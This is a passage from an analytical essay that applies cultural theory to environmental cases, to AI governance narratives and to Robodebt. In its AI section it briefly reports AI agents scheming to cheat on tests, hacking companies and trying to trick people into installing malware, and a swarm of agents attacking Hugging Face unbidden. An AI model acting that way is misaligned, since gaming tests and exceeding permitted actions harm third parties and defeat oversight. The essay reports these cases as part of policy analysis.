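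Mary Durfee, a specialist in environmental policy, thought the approach promising but the execution badly flawed. *When the Natural World Presents Facts to Political Theorists* (Durfee, 2002) challenged Verweij's claim that his cases were alike in all relevant respects except one. The countries were all industrial democracies, but he was comparing a river with lakes. Water takes a few weeks at most to flow from Basel to the sea but stays in Lake Superior for nearly two centuries, so a lake can remain contaminated long after factories have cleaned up.

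This objection would seriously undermine a comparison of water samples. It matters less for a comparison of what factories discharge, which is how Verweij describes his own. In his rejoinder, he says that Durfee misrepresented, among other things, what he had inferred from water samples. The physical difference may still matter in another way. A river carries one country's waste past the next country's waterworks, so people downstream have a constant reason to press those upstream, whatever their political culture.

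The Rhine's recovery has other possible explanations. In November 1986 a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel washed pesticides into the river and killed fish for hundreds of kilometres. The following year the Rhine states agreed to halve their discharges of priority pollutants between 1985 and 1995, and they met that goal for most of them. A public disaster and a simple target might have achieved much of this under many styles of politics. *From open sewer to salmon* draws instead on theories of international regimes and negotiation, and looks at how states can settle a dispute by trading concessions. Historians have also questioned how recent the change was. *The Rhine as One River* (Van de Grift and Sanders, 2022) traces it to the 1950s, when many governments and private groups were already fighting over the pollution.

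With only two watersheds, there are more candidate explanations than cases. Verweij's account is plausible and fits the puzzle he started with, which is that firms did more than they had to. Confirming it would require checking whether factories are also clean on other rivers where politics is cooperative and the law is lax.

### Landslides in Nocera Inferiore

In 2005 a landslide killed several people in Nocera Inferiore, a town at the foot of Monte Albino in southern Italy. An emergency commission proposed new protective structures, and its funding grew from €2.7 million to €7.2 million. Residents rejected the first proposals. According to a letter from a town councillor, delays at the regional civil protection authority kept the funds from ever being spent.

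A European research project called SafeLand then started a participatory process in 2010. Scolobig, Thompson and Linnerooth-Bayer (2016), in *Compromise not consensus*, describe how it ran. The Thompson here is Michael Thompson, so one of the founders of the theory was involved. The steps were roughly these:

1. The researchers read documents and press coverage, interviewed important local people and surveyed residents. They received 373 completed questionnaires.
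2. They used this material to write out the competing accounts of the problem and of what to do about it.
3. Engineers turned these accounts into three packages of protective measures. Linnerooth-Bayer, Scolobig and colleagues (2016), in *Expert engagement in participatory processes*, regard this as a new role for experts, who usually recommend the one option they consider best. Each package had to stay within a given budget.
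4. A group of residents, whom the researchers had chosen for their differing views, discussed the packages in a series of meetings. Other activities were open to the whole town.
5. The group recommended a compromise in 2011.

The interviews and meetings involved 43 local people. The University of Salerno supplied detailed maps of the hazard, which covered 520 buildings. The participants kept their basic beliefs throughout and never agreed on what the problem was. They also still disagreed about which areas were most in danger and whether to build barriers lower down the slope, especially on private land. But they agreed on a plan with elements of all three packages.

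This is an impressive result for a town where the previous plan had made no progress. It also fits the theory's claim that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

But the organisers had made some kind of compromise likely by telling participants from the beginning that the three packages were only a starting point and that the aim was a compromise. They had also picked people whose views differed in the expected ways, so it is no surprise that those views came up. There were three packages because there are three active solidarities. Scolobig and colleagues think fatalism also has a part to play, but a much smaller one, because it erodes the ties between people.

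Progress after 2011 was less impressive. According to weADAPT's *Co-designed nature-based solution in Nocera Inferiore, Italy*, tendering lasted from 2012 to 2018, and the region transferred the money only in 2018. Builders then repaired the slope, reinforced three channels with stone and vegetated wire baskets to slow erosion, installed small debris barriers, and laid paths at the foot of the mountain. The work cost €637,000, less than a tenth of the sum once set aside. The page does not evaluate how well the protection works or mention any other town that has copied it.

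weADAPT also offers reasons why the town might have ended up with these works anyway. The council had refused large concrete structures, and the townspeople supported it. Environmental associations had favoured low-impact measures from the start. A shortage of money was one of the main reasons for choosing natural methods over concrete. The works as built look closest to what the environmental groups wanted, so it isn't obvious how much of the other two packages survived the tendering. Anna Scolobig, who helped to design the process, also collected the data for this account. Her candour about the delays makes it more believable, but an outsider might have asked residents whether they felt any safer.

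Scolobig and colleagues claim in *Compromise not consensus* that a process is more likely to find a clumsy solution, if one exists, when it gives everyone access and makes the parties respond to one another. That condition affects every later case. The claim is sensible practical advice, but it is hard to test as a theory because organisers can explain any failure by saying that no clumsy solution existed.

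### A warning system in Upper Austria

Some of the same researchers later used a similar approach in the Austrian town of Gmunden, which needed a system to warn residents of landslides. Preuner, Scolobig and colleagues report a more mixed outcome in *A Participatory Process to Develop a Landslide Warning System*. With help from experts, the participants could settle technical questions, such as how the alarm should reach people, but not who would pay for long-term monitoring or be legally responsible for it.

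The authorities wanted residents to share responsibility for the system, but residents were reluctant to take it on. In the Norwich survey, too, most residents preferred to leave the safety of a chemical factory to a regulator. Designers could easily misjudge such cases if they assume that ordinary people always want more control.

Gmunden also shows a kind of failure that the slogan "all voices heard" doesn't cover, in which people listen carefully to one another but nobody wants to pay for the solution. A noise limit on a street of bars would have the same problem if the council, the owners and the residents all refused to maintain the meters.

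### How supporters choose their cases

Supporters of the theory chose, described and judged most of these cases, and the same few people appear repeatedly. Verweij compared the Rhine with the Great Lakes and later graded the climate predictions, and Thompson worked on both Nocera Inferiore and the climate stories. They know the cases well, and their support for the theory doesn't make their accounts false, but researchers looking for clumsy successes will notice the successes first.

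Verweij and colleagues claim that successful solutions tend to combine the different perspectives. Even an honestly compiled list of successes is weaker evidence than it seems that combining perspectives helps. Suppose that 90 out of every 100 policies in democracies combine several perspectives to some extent, because governments have to satisfy several groups. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 succeed and that combining perspectives makes no difference. Then about 36 of the 40 successes will combine perspectives, which looks like strong support for the theory, but so will about 54 of the 60 failures. Someone who counted only the successes would not see that combining perspectives had no effect.

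Counting clumsy solutions requires a measure of clumsiness, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Scolobig and colleagues treat the fact that the final plan contained elements of all three packages as evidence of a clumsy solution. Kyoto might pass that test, since it combined targets, trading and exemptions. If the test is whether the parties responded to one another, the Rhine would probably score higher than the Great Lakes, though the main parties had a voice in both. Two researchers could easily score the same policy in opposite ways and both cite cultural theorists in support.

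A limited search in October 2026 found no study that scores many policies for clumsiness and then compares their outcomes. Until such a study exists, the cases are more useful as illustrations of how a clumsy process might work than as evidence that such processes usually work better than the alternatives.

### What the successful cases had in common

With that caution, Nocera Inferiore, the Rhine and Arsenal's search for a stadium do share some features that a designer might look for.

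These clumsy solutions took a long time. The compromise in Nocera Inferiore came six years after the landslide, and the builders arrived seven years after that. People had been fighting over the Rhine since the 1950s. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a clumsy process in an emergency, although emergencies often prompt people to negotiate. The landslide did so in Nocera Inferiore, and the Sandoz fire had a similar effect on the Rhine.

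Two of the three cases had a convenor that brought the parties together and kept working on the problem. In Nocera Inferiore it was a research team with European funding, and on the Rhine it was an international commission dating from 1950. A convenor that isn't one of the rivals probably helps, because people are more likely to accept the discussion as fair. But Arsenal's solution came about by accident, so a convenor may not be essential.

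The parties could also block one another's plans. Residents blocked Arsenal's first plan, and the people of Nocera Inferiore turned down the first protective works. Without that power, the club and the emergency commission would have had little reason to look for anything better. People might lose this kind of leverage if AI takes over much of what they do. But the power to block isn't enough by itself. Campaigners and companies around the Great Lakes could obstruct one another in court, and according to Verweij, this made matters worse.

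In each case, somebody also came up with a new option. Arsenal found another site, engineers in Nocera Inferiore drew up three packages where there had been one plan, and companies on the Rhine found they could go further than the law required. Developing such options often takes technical skill, and somebody has to pay for the work.

But Kyoto had most of these features too. Negotiators worked on it for thirteen years between the Rio summit and its entry into force, the United Nations convened them, and the United States and Russia could each do great damage by refusing to join. It also included a new idea, emissions trading. One difference may be that a country could leave Kyoto and carry on much as before, as Canada did. The residents of Nocera Inferiore couldn't leave their mountain so easily, and many fiercely opposed relocation. With so few cases this is only a guess, but it is a reason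 to ask of any proposed clumsy process whether the most powerful party could leave without much harm to itself.

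## How the three active perspectives describe AI's growing influence

Thompson and Verweij's climate stories each have a setting, a villain, heroes and a remedy, and much of the argument about AI fits the same outline. The AI stories below, one for each of the three active solidarities, combine material mostly from documents from 2025 and 2026. No single document contains any of these stories in full.

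| | Setting | Villain | Heroes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Systems that advance faster than anyone can check them | Companies that race ahead of the safeguards | Independent evaluators and responsible officials | Official testing, with the power to block a model |
| Individualist | A powerful tool whose best uses nobody can know in advance | Alarmists, and big firms that want rules to keep rivals out | Inventors, small firms and people who share their models | Fewer barriers and a free choice among competing systems |
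| Egalitarian | An unequal society in which a handful of companies decide for everyone | Those companies and their investors | Campaigners, workers and the communities that AI affects | Public control, shared gains and a right to refuse |

### The hierarchical story

Hierarchists worry that nobody competent has enough authority to hold AI back. In their view, companies test their own products while racing to release them, and customers can't judge whether a model is safe. Specialists could judge if they were able to examine the models, but someone would also need the power to act on their findings.

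In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, cite reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They warn that if researchers can't reliably prevent this, the systems that keep society running are at risk.

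Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar case in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he also asks regulators to approve AI-discovered drugs more quickly. So a hierarchist may want officials to act faster as well as have more power.

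American officials already restrict some AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

Hierarchists notice that delegation can go wrong where the public can't see it. If an AI agent inside a company attacks a system nobody asked it to touch, customers and campaigners will probably hear about it late, while an inspector with access to the company's records might catch it early. Hierarchists also notice that a careful company can't make other companies follow its example.

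They are less alert to losses that no safety test would catch. The hundred thousand shopkeepers who let a program choose their suppliers could all be using one that passed every official test. Those tests can show that the program works, but not whether so many decisions should go to programs at all. The power to block a model also concentrates influence in the agency that holds it and in the few companies that can afford to satisfy the agency.

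### The individualist story

Individualists say that AI lets one person do the work of ten, and that people will discover its best uses by trying things. They think the danger comes from officials who panic and from established companies that welcome rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

The investor Marc Andreessen gave a full version of this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev analyse in *The Stories We Govern By*. Andreessen calls markets a "discovery machine" and argues that they are how people take care of strangers. He treats builders as heroes and dismisses people who worry about ethics or safety as Luddites or communists.

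Governments and companies have since made narrower versions of the argument. A 2025 White House order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI treats regulation largely as an obstacle. The order is only partly individualist, because a country's rank is a hierarchical concern, and a trader who only wants to be left alone has no special reason to care which country leads.

The dispute over open-weight models is closer to the pure story. Anyone can download and run such a model without the developer's permission. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that leading labs publicly championed openness in July 2026. Anthropic was more guarded. The programmer Willison quotes it warning that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and also stating that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

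Individualists notice that rules can concentrate influence. A start-up may not survive a year of official testing that would barely affect a large company. For the medicine company described earlier, individualists would favor competition, since its directors would lose most of their power if other people could run an equally good system. They also recognize that people often delegate because it improves their lives, as when a shopkeeper lets a program do the ordering and gets home in time for dinner.

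They tend to overlook that competition can force the same shopkeeper to use the program even if she would rather choose her own stock. Competition also hasn't prevented a few companies from dominating AI development. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies now dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up.

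### The egalitarian story

Egalitarians ask who gave a few companies the right to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei manage the response. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf favours regulation, as hierarchists do, but unlike them he cares at least as much about who holds power as about whether they are competent.

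The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), another organisation that Oldenburg and Papyshev study, proposes a more detailed remedy. In its 2022 research philosophy, DAIR wants people from affected communities to take part in research from the first idea to publication, and to be paid for it. It also considers it legitimate to refuse to build a harmful system.

Campaigners have also demanded public consent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, introduced a statement on superintelligence that drew over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in" (quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). The condition about scientists is hierarchical and the one about the public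 is egalitarian. The signatories don't specify how to measure either.

A similar argument applies between countries. Amodei has proposed that democracies coordinate on AI, and the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that this leaves out too many of the people at risk. It recommends giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber threats a central role in setting standards. But it would also give an international body authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems, so it combines an egalitarian view of who should take part with a hierarchical remedy.

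Egalitarians notice that concentrated influence can harm people even when the AI is safe and obedient. An egalitarian would ask why a dozen directors at the medicine company should decide who gets treated, even if a safety inspector found nothing wrong there and a defender of free markets admired the company's success.

They have more trouble when nobody is to blame. Members of a food cooperative might vote unanimously to let an AI system do the ordering, then write the work rota, and eventually settle disputes between members. Nobody would have gained power over anyone else, but the members would run very little of their own shop. Refusing a useful system can also harm a community, which may lose business to another that accepts it or go without a treatment that would have helped.

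Some of those who tell the story in public are also not the people it is about, such as Karpf, a commentator, and Toda, a research institute. A union whose members are losing work to AI might well care more about wages and staffing than about who should control frontier AI.

### The employees' letter

Real documents often mix the stories. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints in full. The signatories write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They say each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they ask the US government to support an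 international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The AI developers don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that their statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

Most of this is hierarchical. No country can protect safe progress in AI alone, so governments have to organise it, as with the climate in the story that leads to a formal treaty. The individualist element is the promise of a "dramatically better future" and the decision to leave today's pace alone. The egalitarian element is slight, since "society at large" appears only in a list of those who may need more time.

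The signatories' own comments express a wider range of views. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes to set the pace and companies to be more open about how they train their models, so that the public can judge. A colleague who goes by viemccoy also signed, but promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks people may come to want an indefinite ban.

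So the signatories, like the residents of Nocera Inferiore, agreed on a step without agreeing on the reasons for it. Their agreement may resemble a small clumsy solution, but it is less specific than the residents' agreement on particular works with a price. The signatories left open when to slow down, by how much and who should decide, and Wolfe and viemccoy would probably disagree on those points.

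Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, complained about this vagueness. He wrote that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break into other companies today or machines that replace humanity in the future. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and allowed more people to sign. Both are probably right, since vague wording is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but officials could also satisfy it by funding a few studies.

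Whatever their outlooks, the signatories also work in the same industry, so their range of opinions can't replace hearing from people outside it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list as it stood at launch, has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. By one count in Mowshowitz's post, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, though the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

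### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei signed the letter and went further six weeks later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies should now slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he fears this could advance faster than people's ability to control the results. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

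His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

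The evaluators are a hierarchical idea, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that passing laws takes time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

The individualist side is clearer in his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices because they benefit from doing so. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

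The egalitarian perspective appears in the first essay, where Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate. But none of the three steps gives the public a role in making decisions, which is roughly what Karpf objects to.

The plan's content draws on each active solidarity, though very unequally. It does worse as a process, because one executive wrote it. The sequel partly answers the charge that the industry wants to police itself, since Amodei proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei means these as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, in which federal law would override state laws. Mowshowitz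 also doubts that the race to the top is a good trade-off, because leading it requires Anthropic to race towards more powerful AI.

Both pacing documents are mainly about one kind of delegation, AI companies handing AI research over to AI. The remedy could make concentration worse, because leading companies that agree on how fast anyone may go may also protect their lead. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, expects a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust issues. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, accused him of seeking "regulatory monopolies". This complaint sounds egalitarian, although *Global Times* is a state newspaper and not really opposed to hierarchy.

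Donald Trump rejected the slowdown for a different reason. According to Alberto, he said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Like individualists, he describes AI as a contest, but one between nations rather than traders.

These examples suggest that it is better to classify arguments than authors. Amodei made a mostly hierarchical case in June but praised the invisible hand in the sequel, so labelling him a hierarchist would leave out half of what he proposes.

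### Three narratives found without cultural theory

Oldenburg and Papyshev also identified three groups, but they used a different theory, which concerns how collective visions of technology shape policy. They compared one text from each group on its vision of the future, how much it holds that people can still change that future, the social order it favours, and the role it gives science. The texts were MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) for those who fear human extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and DAIR's research philosophy for scholars who criticise AI's present harms.

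Accelerationists match individualists closely. They believe in markets and trial and error, and see officials as the main obstacle. Critical scholars match egalitarians almost as well, since they care about inequality and want affected communities to share authority. Two different theories lead to such similar lists, which makes it less likely that cultural theorists are forcing AI into old categories.

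However, the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose their groups in advance, by how each assesses risk, and then picked a prominent manifesto for each. Manifestos tend to stick to one view more than ordinary policy arguments do, so the method couldn't have shown whether a fourth group exists or whether most people hold mixed views. A better test would use a collection like the 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act that Bakiner examined in an earlier study they cite. Researchers could sort the responses by setting, villain, heroes and remedy, without knowing who wrote them, and count how many fit none of the stories.

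MIRI is the hardest to place. Its remedy, a global "off switch" under international control, sounds hierarchical, but its view of the danger is much closer to the egalitarian image of a ball on an upturned basin. Hierarchists believe that experts can find the limits within which a danger is manageable, while MIRI holds that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy humanity. MIRI also distrusts the researchers and companies who know most about the technology.

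Ordinary regulators have no narrative of their own on this list. The EU AI Act sorts systems into risk categories and gives the riskier ones stricter duties. The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of computing power above which developers faced extra rules. Trying to find a limit and enforce it is typically hierarchical, yet Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss both as policies that absorb other groups' visions, and they link the AI Act partly to critical scholarship. Someone who used their three groups to decide whom to invite to a meeting might overlook civil servants who expect neither disaster nor miracles from AI and want procedures followed properly.

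They also conclude that all three groups are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That is fair to Andreessen, who writes as if any alternative to free markets must fail. It is less fair to DAIR, because warning that harm will occur unless someone acts to prevent it isn't determinism.

### What surveys of values and AI have found

If the stories reflect how people more generally see AI, people with egalitarian values should be warier of it than people with individualist values. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* In April and May 2021, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students at Georgia Tech who had just taken a graduate course in AI. Most of the students worked in computing, though only about 12%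 worked directly on AI.

The researchers measured only individualism and egalitarianism, using four statements for each adapted from Kahan's scales, so they had no separate measures of hierarchy or fatalism. They also measured general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. Respondents then rated on five-point scales whether AI would benefit them and society, whether people should use it and manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it.

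For the general public, the researchers compared a statistical model that included all four values with one that removed their direct effects on opinions about AI. Both models kept background characteristics such as age, income and politics. The explained variance was as follows:

| Opinion about AI | With the four values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| It will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
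| People should use it | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| It needs careful management | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate it | 20.1% | 8.4% |

The values add about 12 to 15 percentage points to the variance explained in every row except support for use. In that row, both models also include whether people expect AI to benefit them or society, which predicts most of their support for using it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also advise some caution about the variance explained in that row.

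These gains look large compared with the 5% of variance in perceived risk that Sjöberg found the older cultural scales explained, but they come from all four values combined. The scepticism scale includes the statement "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", and agreement with it is bound to predict opinions about AI. The table therefore can't show how much individualism and egalitarianism contribute by themselves.

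Individualists tended to support the use of AI, as expected. Egalitarians did too, which is surprising because they are usually more sceptical of new technology. Among the general public, egalitarianism was even associated with more support for autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies.

Part of the link between support for AI and both individualism and egalitarianism may simply reflect a tendency to agree with survey statements. The researchers worded all the statements about these two values positively, after reversed ones had worked badly in pilots. A respondent with this tendency would score high on both values and might also agree that people should use AI. This can't be the whole explanation, because the statements measuring scepticism about technology were also worded positively, yet more sceptical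 respondents tended to support AI less. The answers also date from about eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT, when most people had little direct experience of such systems.

Even if the result holds today, it is consistent with Karpf's version of the egalitarian story, because someone can like using AI and still object to three or four companies controlling it. The survey had no question about such control. But if the result holds, a policy designer shouldn't expect egalitarians to oppose AI as such.

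Technology workers probably won't represent the individualist perspective either. The Georgia Tech students scored about half a standard deviation lower than the public on individualism and about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on egalitarianism. Their support for using AI was 1.17 points higher on the five-point scale, but their support for government regulation was practically the same as the public's.

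European evidence on this is less direct. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) used answers from 7,855 people in ten countries, collected in November 2019. About 58% thought ethical AI needed public policy intervention, while 18% thought the industry could deal with the issues itself. The researchers compared countries by how threatened their people tend to feel by uncertainty, a national score that does not measure grid or group. People in countries with higher scores were more likely to worry that nobody would answer for what AI does.

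People's preferences for regulation varied with what worried them about AI. Those who feared having nobody to complain to when something went wrong leaned only towards government regulation. Those who feared unclear responsibility, for example after a self-driving car crash, could lean towards government regulation, industry self-regulation or both. A general question about trust in AI would have missed this difference, which matters for delegation because the practical question there is often whom to call.

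## Combining rules, markets and grassroots voice when decisions are delegated to AI

In the 2019 European survey, some people feared that they would have nobody to complain to when AI got something wrong. An agency that delegates decisions to software can hire someone to take complaints, but it has other options too. The political scientist Christopher Hood described four in *The Art of the State* (1998), which applies Mary Douglas's ideas to public management. Much of what he wrote about controlling officials also applies to software that does their work.

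### Four ways to control an official

Imagine a tax office where some inspectors take bribes to reduce people's bills. The government could respond in four ways, one for each solidarity.

| Form of control | Solidarity | In the tax office | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Hierarchy | Auditors check the inspectors' files and punish offenders | Too much trust in experts and procedures |
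| Competition | Individualism | Taxpayers choose which office handles their return, and popular offices earn more | People put their own gain before the public's |
| Mutual supervision | Egalitarianism | Inspectors decide cases in pairs and answer to their colleagues | Colleagues can't settle disputes, or they protect one another |
| Contrived randomness | Fatalism | Head office moves inspectors without warning, so none of them can promise a favour for next year | Apathy, because planning seems pointless |

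Fourcultures' blog post *Four types of institutional control* matches the controls to the solidarities in this way. Liu's *Research on Failure and Disintegration in Western Public Management* summarises the typical failures. Contrived randomness is the least familiar control. According to Scott's *Regulating the Public Sector*, Hood thought that governments underused it, though they do reassign tax officials at random and make surprise inspections of schools and prisons.

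Governments often rely on oversight, but *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age* (Hood and Scott, 2000) points out that overseers may grow too sympathetic to the people they oversee, know much less than those people do, or concentrate on whatever is easiest to check. The paper also discusses Michael Power's argument that auditors often check an organisation's controls without looking at its work, though it notes that he offered no systematic evidence. An auditor of an AI system could make the same mistake by confirming that a person signs every decision without checking how often that person disagrees with the AI.

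Contrived randomness seems to fill a gap in the theory of clumsy solutions, which gave fatalists no route of their own, but it doesn't give them a voice. Head office controls the inspector by putting him in a fatalist's position, where he can't predict or influence what happens to him. Randomness does more for members of the public who have given up, because a random check can reach someone who would never complain.

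Combining the four controls is also likely to cause trouble. Hood (1995), in *Control Over Bureaucracy*, argued that the more a government relies on one control, the worse its side effects become, until it may achieve the opposite of what the government intended. He expected the six possible pairs to be unstable too, partly because the controls undermine one another. For example, inspectors who compete for bonuses have less reason to help colleagues catch mistakes. This argument is theoretical, and a mixture that breaks down slowly may still be worth having if someone keeps adjusting it.

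Algorithms can strengthen or weaken each control. In *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017), Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken suggest that algorithms could make oversight more precise but also more intrusive. Better rankings could sharpen competition, but bots could corrupt the rankings. People would have more information when they debate a service, though data analysts might dominate the debate. Regulators could look beyond a few predictable indicators, which would make cheating harder, but they might not understand the patterns an algorithm finds. Lodge and Mennicken present these as potential effects, so a real failure is better evidence of which ones matter.

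### How Robodebt worked

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover money from people it believed had been overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme ran for more than four years even though Australia had independent courts, a tribunal for benefit disputes, an ombudsman and a free press.

Robodebt automated a rule and used no machine learning. A computer compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the income each person declared to the benefits agency every fortnight. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the agency spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. But the law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so averaging could give the wrong amount for anyone whose income varied.

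Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly declares no income while she claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The agency concludes that she hid A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits and sends her a bill.

Officials had sometimes used averaging before, but usually after someone had looked into the case. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The agency had been reviewing about 20,000 such cases a year and was soon starting 20,000 a week.

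Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the scheme "recovered" A$1.76 billion, but this is probably the amount the government claimed, since later refunds were less than half of it. The official inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

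### Why it took so long to stop

Officials knew early on that averaging might be illegal. According to the Law Society Journal, social services minister Scott Morrison signed a document in February 2015 that mentioned averaging might require a change in the law. The proposal sent to Cabinet mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacles.

The public objected strongly once the letters went out. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme faced heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it for almost three more years. Volunteers ran a website called #NotMyDebt, where people who had thought they were alone could compare their letters. This was a move from fatalism towards egalitarianism, because people who had been dealing with the agency separately gained stronger group ties.

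Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the scheme survived these decisions and several inquiries by oversight agencies. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, and the department could cancel one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that the Royal Commission later criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

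A Federal Court case brought by legal aid lawyers led the government to concede in November 2019 that it had no lawful basis for the debt of one of their clients, Deanna Amato. The government also stopped raising debts on averaging alone. The law firm Gordon Legal had also started a class action that year, which the government settled in 2020. According to TRT World, the settlement covered over A$720 million in unlawfully claimed debts, a further A$400 million in unlawful demands, and A$112 million in compensation. The compensation averaged about A$280 each for 400,000 people.

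The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and made 57 recommendations. Its head, Catherine Holmes, accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality, according to The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023). The claimants used new evidence uncovered by the inquiry to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

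### Who was missing at the design stage

The most obviously missing group is the people who would receive the letters. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency design its policies with emphasis on the people they are meant to serve, which suggests it hadn't. A few recipients with casual jobs could have told officials that their pay changed from one fortnight to the next.

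Caseworkers had little influence either. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the agency, sent her managers detailed warnings about the scheme in 2017 and later testified to the inquiry. Nobody represented the individualist concern about cost, which would have meant making the agency pay for its mistakes. Field notes in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that the package was meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Wrong debts counted towards those savings as long as people paid them.

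The hierarchical voice was the most surprising one to be missing. Government lawyers had doubts about averaging, but those doubts never reached Cabinet. Australia arguably only had to follow its own law and didn't need a clumsy solution, but officials who wanted the savings controlled what ministers read. A claimants' group with a right to see the proposal, or a budget office that deducted the expected cost of wrong debts, would have given the lawyers' doubts another way to reach ministers.

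Robodebt is an imperfect guide to AI because anyone could check its formula by hand. Once a lawyer had shown why averaging was wrong in one case, the same argument applied to thousands of others. An AI system that reads medical letters and housing contracts may make mistakes that have no common formula, so an agency would learn little about its other decisions from a successful appeal.

### An illustration: a benefits agency that uses AI

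A hypothetical agency uses an AI system to approve or refuse 100,000 housing benefit claims every quarter. The design below uses one control from each solidarity. The figures are invented, and no one has tested the whole combination.

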